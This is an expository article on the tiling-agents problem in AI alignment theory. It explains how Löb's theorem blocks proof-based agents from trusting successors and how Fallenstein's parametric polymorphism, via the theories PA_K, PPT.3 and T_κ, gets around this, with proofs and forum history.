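# Trusting Successors for an Unspecified Number of Steps: The Theory T_κ and Parametric Polymorphism

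## Why an agent cannot simply trust a successor that reasons as it does

In the theory of self-modifying agents, parametric polymorphism is a method that lets a program that acts only on mathematical proofs approve a successor that works from the same axioms. Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, devised it in 2012. It uses a constant symbol, κ, for a natural number whose value the axioms don't specify. The method addresses a difficulty that comes from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem.

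Fallenstein and Soares argue in *Vingean Reflection* that if artificial agents become able to improve themselves, the first agent's reasoning about its later versions needs to be reliable, even when those versions are far more intelligent than it is. The first agent cannot check such a successor by predicting its every action, and if it could, it would gain little by building it. It therefore has to reason in general terms about whatever the successor may do.

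### An agent that acts on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff stated the problem precisely in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents very like itself, which approve others in turn, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Their agent has a goal, G, and a list of possible actions. It also has a base theory, T, which is its ordinary mathematics. T may be Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual first-order axioms for the natural numbers, or some stronger theory that is true of those numbers. (Arithmetic can describe any computation, so it can also describe a toy world that runs as a program, with the agents inside it.) The agent takes an action b only when it has found a proof in T of this sentence, which Good(b) will abbreviate:

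> If b happens, then either G comes about or the default outcome does.

The rule for when an agent may act, here "T proves Good(b)", is its licensing criterion. An agent that finds no such proof does nothing. The result is the default outcome, which is assumed to be harmless. The agent may miss opportunities, but it does no damage as long as what it proves is true.

Now let one of the possible actions be the building of a second agent, with the same goal, the same theory T and the same licensing criterion. To keep things simple, suppose the second agent will take at most one action. The parent wants to prove that building it is good. If the successor does nothing, the default outcome follows and all is well. If it takes some action c, the parent would like to reason as follows:

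1. The successor takes c only if it has found a proof in T of Good(c).
2. So if the successor takes c, then T proves Good(c).
3. If T proves Good(c), then Good(c).
4. So if the successor takes c, then G or the default outcome comes about.

The parent only needs to inspect the successor's program to establish lines 1 and 2, and line 4 follows from the lines before it. The argument therefore depends on whether the parent can justify line 3, the step from "the successor proved that its action is good" to "the action is good".

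Line 3 is an instance of the soundness schema of T, which consists of the sentences "if T proves φ, then φ" for every formula φ. (Where φ contains a variable, as Good(c) does, the sentence covers every value of the variable.) A parent that already had the successor's proof would not need the schema, because it could check the proof and accept the conclusion, regardless of who found the proof. The parent needs the schema for proofs it has not seen, which are the only ones that make a successor worth having.

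### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Both theorems concern what a theory can prove about its own proofs. Kurt Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers, so one can check by calculation whether a given number codes a proof in T of a given sentence φ. "T proves φ" then becomes the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of φ in T", which logicians abbreviate as □φ. A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so the consistency of T can also be written in arithmetic, as "not □(0 = 1)", or Con(T) for short.

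The theorems hold for any T that can carry out enough reasoning about its own proofs. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* spells out what that takes. A computer must be able to decide what counts as an axiom of T, T must be able to handle the coding, and the box must meet three conditions:

- if T proves A, then T proves □A;
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- T proves □A → □□A.

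PA meets them, and so does any theory that adds a computable list of further axioms to PA. For such a T:

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T). By Löb's theorem, if T proves □A → A for some sentence A, then T proves A.

Martin Löb proved his theorem in 1955 in answer to a question from Leon Henkin. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. T proves □H → H by the construction of H, so by Löb's theorem it also proves H.

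That a consistent theory cannot contain its own soundness schema now takes three lines.

1. Suppose T contains its soundness schema. Then one of its axioms is □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1.
2. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1.
3. T also proves that 0 is not 1, so T is inconsistent.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from the same argument. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the axiom in the first line is equivalent in T to Con(T), so a T that proved Con(T) would also be inconsistent.

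The agent's problem extends beyond the single absurd case. By Löb's theorem, as the same chapter points out, a consistent T proves an instance of the schema exactly when it proves A itself. When A is Good(c), this means that if T proves "if T proves Good(c), then Good(c)", then T already proves Good(c), with no mention of any successor. So this approach lets the parent trust the successor on exactly those actions that the parent could have licensed itself.

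One looser licensing criterion fails because it would make the agent approve every action. Gödel's methods allow one to construct a sentence Fine(b) equivalent to "Good(b), or T proves Fine(b)", and the criterion lets the agent take action b whenever T proves Fine(b). It is meant to work because a chain of proofs about proofs would eventually end in a proof of Good(b), but the chain need not end that way. By the construction of Fine(b), T proves □Fine(b) → Fine(b) for every action b. Löb's theorem then implies that T proves Fine(b), much as it does for Henkin's sentence, so the agent would approve b whether or not it is good.

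The soundness schema is still true if the axioms of T are true of the natural numbers, because then everything T proves is true. A person who accepts T therefore has good reason to accept the schema as well. But adding the schema to T produces a new, stronger theory, and the same theorems apply to it.

### Trust that runs out

The move can be repeated. T+1 is T together with the soundness schema for T, T+2 is T+1 together with the soundness schema for T+1, and in general T+n is the result of n such rounds. If T is true of the natural numbers, each of these theories is too. Here, one theory trusts another if it proves the other's soundness schema. T+1 trusts T and T+2 trusts T+1, but none of these theories trusts itself.

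Suppose the first agent uses T+3. Its axioms include every sentence of the form "if T+2 proves φ, then φ", so it can fill in line 3 of the argument above for a successor that acts on proofs in T+2. That successor can approve one that uses T+1, which can approve one that uses T. The agent with T can still do ordinary work, but it has no soundness axioms, so it cannot approve a fourth successor that acts on proofs in T. Giving the fourth successor a stronger theory would not help, because that theory also proves everything T proves, so an agent with T that could trust it could also trust T. Starting from T+1000 allows a thousand successors instead of three.

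Successors also get weaker at mathematics, while a theory of self-improvement should let them get stronger. T+1 proves Con(T), which T does not, so each generation has fewer theorems to act on than the one that built it.

Starting from infinity does not help either. *The Unprovability of Consistency* describes a parallel construction for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, in which one adds the statement that ZFC is consistent, then the statement that the enlarged theory is consistent, and so on. One can gather all the finite stages into a single theory and carry on through the infinite ordinals (the numbers that continue the counting sequence past all the finite ones). Gödel's theorem applies again at every stage that still has a computable list of axioms. An agent that begins with T+ω, the union of all the theories T+n, can approve a successor with T+5 or T+5000, but it has to settle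 on some finite n, and the same countdown then begins. Larger ordinals only postpone this, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

Ideally, each agent could pass its theory on unchanged for any number of generations. Fallenstein proposed, roughly, leaving the n in the countdown unspecified. Such a theory must be more than consistent to be any good, and explaining why requires the notion of a model.

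### Models and numbers that are not numbers

The axioms of PA are strings of symbols. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, together with a meaning for each symbol, that makes all the axioms true. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives a silly example for the language of arithmetic. The objects are Athens and Berlin, "0" means Athens, each city is its own successor, and every sum and product is Athens. Under this reading "1 + 2 = 3" is true, but so is "1 = 0". This is not a model of PA, because PA has an axiom that 0 is not the successor of anything, and here 0 is its own successor.

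The intended model, or standard model, consists of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, called the standard numbers, with the usual addition and multiplication. When people call a sentence of arithmetic true without further comment, they mean true in the standard model.

One might hope that enough axioms would leave the standard model as the only one. They never do, and the reason is the compactness theorem for first-order logic, the logic in which PA lives:

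> If every finite subset of a set of sentences has a model, then the whole set has a model.

This follows from Gödel's 1929 theorem that every consistent set of first-order sentences has a model. If the whole set had no model, one could derive a contradiction from it. A derivation is finite and uses only finitely many of the sentences, so those sentences would have no model either.

Suppose we take every true sentence of arithmetic, add a new constant c to the language, and add the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2, and so on. Any finite set of these sentences holds in the standard model if c denotes a number that the set does not exclude. By compactness, there is a model in which all of the sentences hold together. In that model, c is larger than every standard number, because it differs from each of them and, for each n, it is a true sentence of arithmetic that the only numbers up to n are 0,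 1, ..., n. An object like c is called a nonstandard number.

A nonstandard number c behaves like a number in every respect that the axioms can express. It is even or odd, it has a successor, and, because it is not 0, it has a predecessor. The predecessor c − 1 is also nonstandard, because if it were standard, its successor c would be too. For the same reason, subtracting 1 from c any standard number of times never gives a standard number. *The Compactness Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the resulting order as the natural numbers followed by blocks that each look like the whole line of integers, endless in both directions, with further blocks between any two of them.

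### Consistent theories that prove falsehoods

A theory is consistent if it has a model, and it is true of the natural numbers if the standard model is one of its models. Being true of the natural numbers therefore implies consistency, but not the other way around.

A consistent theory can prove a false sentence. The usual example is PA plus the axiom "PA is not consistent", which Solovay (2004) gave in *PA is consistent*, replying to an exercise on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. Raatikainen, in *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements*, explains why this theory is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA), and one can add the negation of any sentence a theory does not prove without contradiction. Yet the added axiom is false if PA is consistent, as nearly everyone assumes. For readers who doubt PA, Solovay offers the same construction with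 Robinson's Q, a much weaker arithmetic, where the argument needs only the most elementary methods.

Every model of this theory contains an object that satisfies the formula "n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". For each particular standard number, PA proves by calculation that the number does not satisfy the formula. The object is therefore a nonstandard number, and nobody could write down or check the "proof" that it codes. The theory also proves its own inconsistency, since a contradiction in PA would be a contradiction in any theory that contains PA. A piece on the Oxford University Press blog (2016) points out a perverse result: such a theory becomes inconsistent if one adds the true claim that it is consistent, but stays consistent if one adds the false claim that it is inconsistent.

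An agent that uses a theory of this kind could fail at its goal. Suppose the goal is to fill a tank and leave the valve shut, and one possible action is to open the valve and run a program that searches through all the numbers for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, then closes the valve when it finds one. PA plus "PA is not consistent" proves that the search will end, and so that the valve will close. The agent's licensing criterion therefore allows the action, and the agent opens the valve. The search never ends, so the valve stays open, and no contradiction will ever appear in the agent's theory to reveal the mistake.

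## The first version: a game of accepting programs and the theory PA_K

Yudkowsky presented the problem publicly before he and Herreshoff wrote it up, in his 2011 Singularity Summit talk "Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence" (discussed on the forum LessWrong in the thread *Official videos from the Singularity Summit*). The first problem in the talk was how a program could rewrite itself completely without losing a little of its trust in mathematics each time. In August 2012 Fallenstein responded with a LessWrong post, *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, which tried a single trick on a toy version of the problem. The proof had a gap, and Fallenstein needed two more attempts to fix it.

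### The game

The toy version is a game against Professor Quirrell from the Harry Potter stories. The player starts with a score of one. In each round, Quirrell shows the source code of a new program, and the player has three options. Taking the winnings ends the game and lets the player keep the score. Self-destructing ends the game and loses everything. Doubling down doubles the score and starts another round, in which the program from the previous round chooses instead of the player.

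Doubling down on a program therefore means accepting it as a successor. Quirrell will cause a self-destruction if he can, so the player should accept only safe programs, meaning those that never self-destruct, never accept a program that self-destructs, never accept a program that accepts one that does, and so on. Fallenstein wanted the game to isolate one part of the problem, so a player has to tell safe rewrites from unsafe ones but doesn't have to judge which of two safe rewrites is better.

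A player could turn down everything and go home with one point. To do better it has to recognise safe programs, and the obvious way is to prove them safe. Fallenstein wrote PA(n) for the theory T+n with PA as T, so PA(0) is PA itself and PA(7) trusts PA(6). For each n there is a program AI(n), which does the following when Quirrell shows it a program p:

- It looks through the first 3^^^3 theorems of PA(n).
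- If one of them is "p is safe", it doubles down.
- Otherwise it takes the winnings.

(The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion 3s in it. It is absurdly large but finite, so the search always ends.)

Suppose AI(7) is in control and Quirrell shows it AI(6). AI(6) contains no instruction to self-destruct, and it accepts only programs that PA(6) proves safe. PA(7) trusts PA(6), so it proves that AI(6) is safe, and AI(7) accepts it.

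Suppose Quirrell shows AI(7) a copy of AI(7). The same argument would need PA(7) to trust itself, which it doesn't. Because the search is finite, a proof in PA(7) could establish whether the copy is safe by going through all 3^^^3 theorems one at a time, but AI(7) would never reach a proof that long. If a kind Quirrell offered AI(6), AI(5) and so on in order, seven doublings would bring the score to 128, and then AI(0) would be in control. AI(0) can accept only programs that plain PA proves safe, such as one that always takes the winnings.

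### Leaving the number of steps open

Fallenstein's solution begins with a weaker notion of safety. A program p is safe for n steps if Quirrell cannot cause a self-destruction within n rounds, counting from the round in which p chooses. Every program is safe for 0 steps. For n > 0, p is safe for n steps exactly when it never self-destructs and every program it accepts is safe for n − 1 steps.

It would be no good to pick a number, say 150, and accept whatever is safe for that many steps. One commenter on the post described a trap for such a player. TRAP_0 self-destructs, and every other TRAP_n accepts TRAP_(n−1) and nothing else. TRAP_151 is safe for 151 steps, so the player accepts it, and Quirrell then offers TRAP_150, TRAP_149 and so on until TRAP_0 blows up. The commenter thought that this refuted Fallenstein's proposal, but it works only against a fixed number. Fallenstein's program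 uses a new constant symbol, K, and the axioms don't fix its value. The theory is as follows:

PA_K is PA, with the symbol K added to its language, plus the axiom "if PA(K) proves C, then C" for every sentence C that does not contain K.

The notation is confusing because PA_K and PA(K) are different theories. PA can describe the rule that gives the axioms of PA(n) for each number n, and "PA(K)" applies that description to the number K, whatever it is. PA_K is the theory that trusts PA(K). If we interpret K as 6, PA_K trusts PA(6), which makes it PA(7). Yudkowsky at first thought the two were the same theory and objected that Löb's theorem would make it inconsistent, until other commenters pointed out the difference.

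The program AI_K looks through the first 3^^^3 theorems of PA_K and doubles down if one of them is "p is safe for K steps".

The half of Fallenstein's argument showing that AI_K is safe was right from the start. If AI_K accepts p, then PA_K proves "p is safe for K steps". Replacing K with the numeral 4 throughout that proof turns each axiom about PA(K) into an axiom about PA(4). PA(5) contains these axioms, so the result is a proof in PA(5) that p is safe for 4 steps. PA(5) proves only truths, so p is safe for 4 steps. The same argument works for every other number, so p is safe without qualification. AI_K does not accept TRAP_151, because replacing K with 152 in a proof that TRAP_151 is safe for K steps would give a proof of a falsehood.

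### The step that failed

It is harder to show that AI_K accepts itself. PA_K has to prove that AI_K is safe for K steps, and the proof has to be short. A proof that followed AI_K through its whole search would be much too long for AI_K to find. Fallenstein's argument avoids any such simulation. It runs inside PA_K:

1. If AI_K accepts p, then PA_K proves "p is safe for K steps".
2. If PA_K proves "p is safe for K steps" and K > 0, then p is safe for K − 1 steps.
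3. So if K > 0, AI_K accepts only programs that are safe for K − 1 steps.
4. AI_K never self-destructs, so AI_K is safe for K steps.

Line 1 comes from the text of the program, and line 4 from the definition of safety (if K is 0, there is nothing to show). The argument doesn't depend on how many theorems AI_K examines, so if it works, AI_K should also accept a variant that examines 4^^^^4 theorems and will find proofs that AI_K could never reach.

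The argument depends on line 2, which plays the role that a soundness schema would have played for AI(7). Fallenstein tried to derive it from the substitution described above. PA itself can prove that if PA_K proves a sentence, then for every n, PA(n+1) proves the same sentence with the numeral n in place of K. Fallenstein then took n to be K − 1. If PA_K proves "p is safe for K steps" and K is above 0, PA(K) proves the corresponding sentence for K − 1. PA_K trusts PA(K), so that sentence should be true.

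Which sentence this is depends on K. If K is 5, it is "p is safe for 4 steps", and if K is 9, it is "p is safe for 8 steps". PA_K has a separate axiom for each of these, but the proof needs a single axiom for "p is safe for K − 1 steps", whatever K may be. PA_K has no such axiom, because its schema admits only sentences without K, and the number of steps must be a numeral such as 4 or 8 rather than an expression such as K − 1.

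The commenter vi21maobk9vp asked how the proof got from "PA_K proves that p is safe" to "p is safe", and Fallenstein noticed the mistake while writing the answer.

### The second attempt

A day after the post, Fallenstein put a new theory into a comment headed *How to cheat Löb’s Theorem*. The full version followed on 22 August 2012 as a post with the same title, *How to cheat Löb's theorem*. The new theory, PPT.2 (the letters stand for "parametric polymorphism trick"), does without the hierarchy PA(0), PA(1), PA(2) and refers to itself instead. It is PA plus this axiom for every sentence C:

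> If K > 0 and PPT.2 proves C, then C with K − 1 in place of K.

C may now contain K. The replacement is also simpler than in the failed proof, which required working out a sentence in PA_K from the value of K. Here we replace the symbol K with the symbols K − 1 when writing down the axiom, so we don't need to know K's value. When C is "p is safe for K steps", the axiom is line 2 of the argument, with PPT.2 in place of PA_K.

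It is line 2 for one program p, though, and that was the next problem. AI_K's successor may meet any program at all, so line 2 has to hold for all programs in a single statement. PPT.2 has one axiom for each program and no means of gathering infinitely many axioms into one. Fallenstein saw this just after posting the comment, and added a note that the axioms did not allow for variables in C. The post of 22 August therefore has a further theory, PPT.3, whose axioms do:

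> For every x: if K > 0 and PPT.3 proves C(x), then C(x) with K − 1 in place of K.

In the axiom, a proof of C(x) means a proof of the sentence with the numeral for x substituted in. Programs have code numbers, so C(x) can be "program x is safe for K steps", and line 2 then holds for every program at once. The other lines still hold for the same reasons. The second attempt therefore repairs the proof, and a program that searches PPT.3 for proofs accepts itself.

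The same change would have fixed the original theory, although neither post mentions this. If PA_K had the axiom "for all x and y, if PA(K) proves that program x is safe for y steps, then program x is safe for y steps", one could set y to K − 1 and derive line 2.

Fallenstein also proved by induction that the axioms of PPT.3 are true whichever ordinary number K stands for. When K = 0, the condition K > 0 fails, so the new axioms hold trivially. If the axioms are true when K is n, they are also true when K is n + 1. A program that acts on PPT.3 therefore accepts only safe programs, for the same reason as AI_K. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper builds on this kind of axiom, using κ in place of K and a general base theory in place of PA.

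PPT.3 refers to its own proofs, so Löb's theorem might seem to be a problem again. Herreshoff raised this concern about an earlier draft, because the sentence 0 = 1 contains no K, so the replacement doesn't change it and the axiom looks like "if the theory proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Fallenstein replied that the axiom has the extra condition K > 0, which the theory cannot prove because its axioms are also true when K is 0.

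Another reader wondered whether substituting a number, say 15, for K would remove the condition. The resulting theory has the axiom "if PPT.2 proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which is harmless. The phrase "PPT.2 proves C" contains only the code number of C, with no K to replace, so it still refers to the old theory, and the new theory trusts PPT.2 rather than itself.

### What PA_K proves without mentioning K

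Leaving K open limits what PA_K can prove. If PA_K proves a sentence that does not contain K, PA(1) already proves it, so logicians call PA_K conservative over PA(1). Replacing K with n throughout a PA_K proof gives a proof in PA(n+1). Replacing K with 0 therefore gives a proof in PA(1), and the sentence it proves is unchanged because it does not contain K.

Fallenstein's post has inst(1, C) here, meaning C with 1 substituted for K, but it should be inst(0, C). By the post's own rule, inst(1, C) yields a proof only in PA(2). The conclusion still holds because inst(0, C) and inst(1, C) are the same sentence when C contains no K.

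The converse also holds. PA(K) contains PA whatever K is, so PA_K trusts PA and proves everything that PA(1) does. PA_K therefore proves exactly the same K-free sentences as PA with one round of soundness axioms. PPT.2 is weaker, since according to Fallenstein it proves the same K-free sentences as PA.

The game offers an example of what this costs, though Fallenstein did not work it out. AI(5) is perfectly safe, yet AI_K will not accept it. Set aside the limit on the search, and suppose PA_K proved that AI(5) is safe for K steps. Write 2 for K, and PA(3) proves that AI(5) is safe for 2 steps, which means among other things that AI(5) never accepts a program that self-destructs at once. An inconsistent PA(5) would prove every program safe, including that one. So PA(3) would prove that PA(5) is consistent, and with it PA(3) itself, which Gödel's theorem forbids. (With the limit on the search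 a proof does exist, but it has to work through the theorems of PA(5) one by one, and AI_K won't get that far.)

So AI_K can hand over control to a copy that searches longer, but not to a program that uses substantially more mathematics. Fallenstein conceded that the theory was "rather weak" in this sense, and suggested adding the axioms K > 1, K > 2 and so on, which would restore the theorems of every PA(n).

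### Where the name comes from

"Parametric polymorphism" is a programming-language term that goes back to Christopher Strachey's 1967 lectures. A function is parametrically polymorphic if one definition works for inputs of every type. The simplest example is the identity function, which returns its input. The same code works for numbers, text and other functions.

The polymorphic identity function can even be applied to itself. In a strict system such as Alonzo Church's simple theory of types, no function can take itself as an input, because it would have to belong to its own input type. Polymorphism allows this because the two copies of the function have the same text, but the outer copy is used at a higher type than the inner one.

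PA_K works in much the same way. Its axioms express trust in PA(7) when K is interpreted as 7, and in PA(6) when K is interpreted as 6. The parent still reasons about a successor one level down, as AI(7) does about AI(6), but with PA_K the parent and successor are the same program.

Fallenstein thought the trick was general. Diagonal arguments, which apply a system to itself to show that something is impossible, underlie the theorems of Cantor, Gödel, Turing and Tarski. Mathematicians usually get around them by replacing one object with a hierarchy, as when they replace a theory that trusts itself with the sequence PA(0), PA(1), PA(2). Fallenstein suggested that one can often get a bit further with objects that exist on several levels of the hierarchy at once.

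Fallenstein acknowledged that the post's approach might be one of the superficial tricks Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already tried, that the proof relied inelegantly on the rounds of the game, and that the approach might not carry over to an agent that maximises expected utility.

### Programs that quote themselves

A program can win Quirrell's game much more easily by accepting p if p is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise taking the winnings. It can check this because a program can contain a description of its own source code, by the same technique that lets quines print their own text. This program is safe and will accept itself forever, but it never changes itself.

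In the comments, Wei Dai proposed a more flexible version. His program accepts p if it can prove that p never self-destructs and that p accepts only what his own program would accept at some setting of its parameter. If p accepts q, then q must have passed the same test, and so must whatever q accepts. The program compares its successor with itself and never has to prove its own theory sound, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. With the parameter set to 3, the program should accept versions set to 4 or even 4^^^^4, which search further and use stronger theories.

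Dai later asked Fallenstein by email for a problem that parametric polymorphism solves and self-quotation does not. Fallenstein had no example yet, but suspected that Dai's test would be too narrow in practice, because someone who wants a successor better than themselves may want to let it do things they wouldn't.

Yudkowsky had a different objection. The self-quoting programs he and Herreshoff had looked at all treated "modify yourself" as a special kind of decision, separate from "do something in the world". But an agent can also build a copy of itself out of transistors, and the special rule doesn't apply to that copy because it is just another object in the world. He wanted an agent that judges every action, including building a successor, by its predicted consequences.

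Dai answered that an agent could choose a single policy for itself and all its copies, and so would not need a separate proof that a copy is harmless. Yudkowsky replied that if a parent can work out its child's exact actions in advance, the child is no smarter than the parent. Another commenter disputed this with a variant of the game in which Quirrell encrypts each program, so that the first program can compute the actions of almost none of its successors. A self-quoting program still wins this variant. That seems a fair reply to the point about prediction, but it doesn't address the point about transistors.

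Nobody in these discussions turned the objection into a precise rule. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) reduced the game to two questions, whether a program would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given successor. A program wins if it and all its successors take the chocolate. *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem*, another LessWrong post, arrived at self-quotation indirectly. Its author expected researchers in the field to reject it but could not find the principle that would rule it out.

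A commenter called Giles had proposed something closer to Fallenstein's idea. Under Giles's definition, a program is quasi-safe if it does not self-destruct at step 0, PA proves that it does not at step 1, PA proves that PA proves that it does not at step 2, and so on. Anyone who accepts that PA is true can remove the layers of proof one by one and conclude that the program is safe. The looser licensing criterion built from the sentence Fine(b) failed because its chain of proofs about proofs could go on forever. Giles's definition avoids this problem because the number of layers equals the number of steps, so the chain is always finite.

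Fallenstein suspected that this was the parametric polymorphism trick in another form. Payor (2025) returned to the idea in *Working through a small tiling result* and credited it to Giles. The agent proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. Payor describes the result as a proof-based agent that trusts a copy of itself to make later decisions.

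## The theory T_κ and its truth for every ordinary value of κ

Nothing in PPT.3 depends on its being built on PA. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper states Fallenstein's method for any base theory T that is true of the natural numbers. The result is T_κ, which has one new axiom for each formula φ(x):

> For every x: if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Without the variable x, the same axiom is κ > 0 → (□φ → φ[κ\κ−1]), where □ stands for provability in T_κ and φ[κ\κ−1] is φ with κ replaced by κ−1. This means roughly that if κ isn't zero, whatever T_κ proves about κ is true of κ−1.

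Suppose φ is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It doesn't mention κ, so the replacement changes nothing, and the axiom is "if κ > 0 and T_κ proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true". If φ is "κ ≤ 4", the replacement turns it into "κ − 1 ≤ 4", which means κ ≤ 5. The axiom is then "if κ > 0 and T_κ proves κ ≤ 4, then κ − 1 ≤ 4".

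PA has no symbol for subtraction, so "κ − 1" is shorthand for the number whose successor is κ, which exists whenever κ > 0. As in PPT.3, the replacement does not change the phrase "T_κ proves φ(x)".

The axioms of T_κ also mention T_κ itself. This self-reference is legitimate because Gödel's methods yield a formula that describes a list of axioms containing that formula, just as a program can contain its own source code. A computer can recognise an axiom by comparing its shape with the schema, without knowing what T_κ proves. So T_κ meets the conditions of Gödel's and Löb's theorems, and both apply to it.

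### Why the axiom lowers κ

The condition κ > 0 would not be enough without the replacement. Consider a simpler theory V, whose new axioms are "if κ > 0 and V proves φ, then φ", with κ left as it is. The following calculation is worked out here and does not come from the 2013 paper. Let φ be the sentence "κ = 0", and reason in V:

1. If κ > 0, the axiom for φ applies, so if V proves κ = 0, then κ = 0.
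2. If κ = 0, then κ = 0 whether or not V proves it.
3. So in both cases, if V proves κ = 0, then κ = 0.

V proves line 3, which has the form □A → A, so by Löb's theorem V also proves κ = 0. This doesn't make V inconsistent, because all its new axioms hold when κ is 0, but it does make V useless, because V's axioms express trust only when κ > 0.

In T_κ, line 1 ends with "then κ − 1 = 0", which means κ = 1. The argument therefore lets T_κ prove at most "if T_κ proves κ = 0, then κ ≤ 1". Löb's theorem requires the conclusion to be the same sentence that T_κ is assumed to prove, but κ ≤ 1 is weaker than κ = 0. Starting again from "κ ≤ 1" gives only "κ ≤ 2", and so on.

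### The proof that the axioms are true

The 2013 paper adapts Fallenstein's induction for PPT.3 to T_κ. It shows that the natural numbers are a model of T_κ when κ is interpreted as any standard number n.

For n = 0, the natural numbers satisfy T by assumption, and each new axiom holds vacuously because its condition κ > 0 is false.

For n = 1 the condition holds, so the axioms make a real claim. Take a sentence φ, and suppose T_κ proves it. (If T_κ doesn't, the axiom for φ holds trivially.)

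1. The natural numbers with κ = 0 make every axiom of T_κ true, as the first case showed.
2. A proof leads from true axioms to true conclusions, so φ is true when κ is 0.
3. When κ is 1, κ − 1 is 0. So "φ with κ − 1 in place of κ", read with κ = 1, makes the same claim as φ read with κ = 0.
4. So "φ with κ − 1 in place of κ" is true when κ is 1, as the axiom requires.

Since φ could be any sentence, all the axioms hold when κ is 1. If φ contains a variable, the same argument works for each of the variable's values, because every standard number has a numeral that can appear in the proof.

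The step from n to n + 1 is no different. The paper writes it as a chain of three implications:

- If "T_κ proves φ" is true with κ = n + 1, it is true with κ = n.
- If "T_κ proves φ" is true with κ = n, then φ is true with κ = n.
- If φ is true with κ = n, then "φ with κ − 1 in place of κ" is true with κ = n + 1.

The argument depends on the first implication. Whether T_κ proves φ is a fact about strings of symbols, so reading κ as 6 instead of 5 does not change which proofs exist. T_κ is simpler in this respect than PA_K, whose axioms refer to proofs in PA(K), a theory that changes with K.

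It follows that T_κ is consistent and has a standard model for each of the values 0, 1, 2 and so on. Any κ-free sentence it proves is true, and any sentence it proves about κ is true of every ordinary number. An agent with T_κ would therefore never open the valve because of a search that doesn't end. It would also never find out what κ is, because everything T_κ proves about κ holds for all ordinary numbers.

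### Why the base theory has to be true

The second implication assumes that the sentence "T_κ proves φ" is true only if there is a real proof that somebody could write down. This assumption is correct in the standard model, but in other models the sentence may be true because of a nonstandard number that "codes a proof", in which case φ may not hold.

The argument can fail if the base theory is consistent but false. For example, let T be PA plus the axiom "PA is not consistent". The natural numbers are not a model of this T, so the base case of the induction fails. T_κ is still consistent, because any model of T becomes a model of T_κ when κ is 0. But if κ > 0, the axiom for the sentence 0 = 1 implies that T_κ is consistent. T_κ also proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that T_κ is inconsistent, since it contains PA. Because of this contradiction, T_κ proves κ = 0, and an agent with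 this theory could not use any of the new axioms to trust a successor.

### Why Löb's theorem does no damage

With the sentence 0 = 1 for φ, the schema has this consequence for every base theory:

> T_κ proves: if κ > 0, then T_κ is consistent.

If T_κ proved κ > 0, it would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. But T_κ cannot prove κ > 0 because, as with PPT.3, the case κ = 0 provides a model in which κ > 0 is false.

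The theory's consistency therefore depends on the trivial case κ = 0, in which every new axiom holds vacuously. An induction starting at κ = 1 would have no base case, because the four lines above use the truth of the axioms for 0 to prove them for 1.

The induction relies on the notion of a sentence being true in the natural numbers. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines this notion for all sentences of arithmetic, so T_κ can't carry out the induction. If T_κ could prove all its own axioms true, it would prove itself consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would then be inconsistent.

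What T_κ can do is establish a series of conditional results. As the second example of the schema showed, it proves that if T_κ proves κ ≤ 4, then κ ≤ 5. Turning this around gives:

> If κ > 5, then T_κ does not prove κ ≤ 4.

If a theory does not prove κ ≤ 4, adding κ > 4 leaves it consistent. So on the assumption κ > 5, T_κ proves that T_κ together with κ > 4 is consistent. Likewise, on the assumption κ > 4, it proves that T_κ together with κ > 3 is consistent, and so on down. This repeats the countdown from T+5 to T+4 to T+3 inside one theory, as a series of assumptions about κ.

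Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite series of theories that extend PA. If each theory in such a series proves the next one sound, all of them have only nonstandard models. So if each agent in an endless line trusted the next one's theory unconditionally, the agents would have to reason from theories that are false of the natural numbers. The theorem does not apply to an endless line of agents that use T_κ, because T_κ does not prove itself sound. It proves only that, if κ > 0, its theorems hold with κ lowered. T_κ accordingly has standard models.

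### How much T_κ proves

This part considers how much the new axioms add. According to Fallenstein, PPT.2, the version without variables, proves the same K-free sentences as PA. The derivations below, worked out for this report, give the corresponding result for T_κ and the strength of each assumption about κ.

**Without any assumption about κ, T_κ proves the same κ-free sentences as T.** T_κ contains T, so it proves everything T proves. Conversely, if T does not prove a κ-free sentence φ, then T has a model in which φ is false. If we interpret κ as 0 in that model, the new axioms all hold because κ > 0 is false. This gives a model of T_κ in which φ is still false, so T_κ does not prove φ either.

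Unlike the induction, this argument works in every model of T, standard or not. It also has a version that deals only with strings of symbols. Take a proof in T_κ and write 0 for κ throughout. Each new axiom then begins "if 0 > 0", which makes it provable in T, so the result is easily filled out into a proof in T. T can verify that this rewriting always works. In short, T proves:

> If T_κ proves φ, then T proves φ with 0 in place of κ.

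Call this the zero rule.

**With κ = 1 as an extra axiom, T_κ proves exactly the κ-free sentences that T+1 proves.** There are two directions to check.

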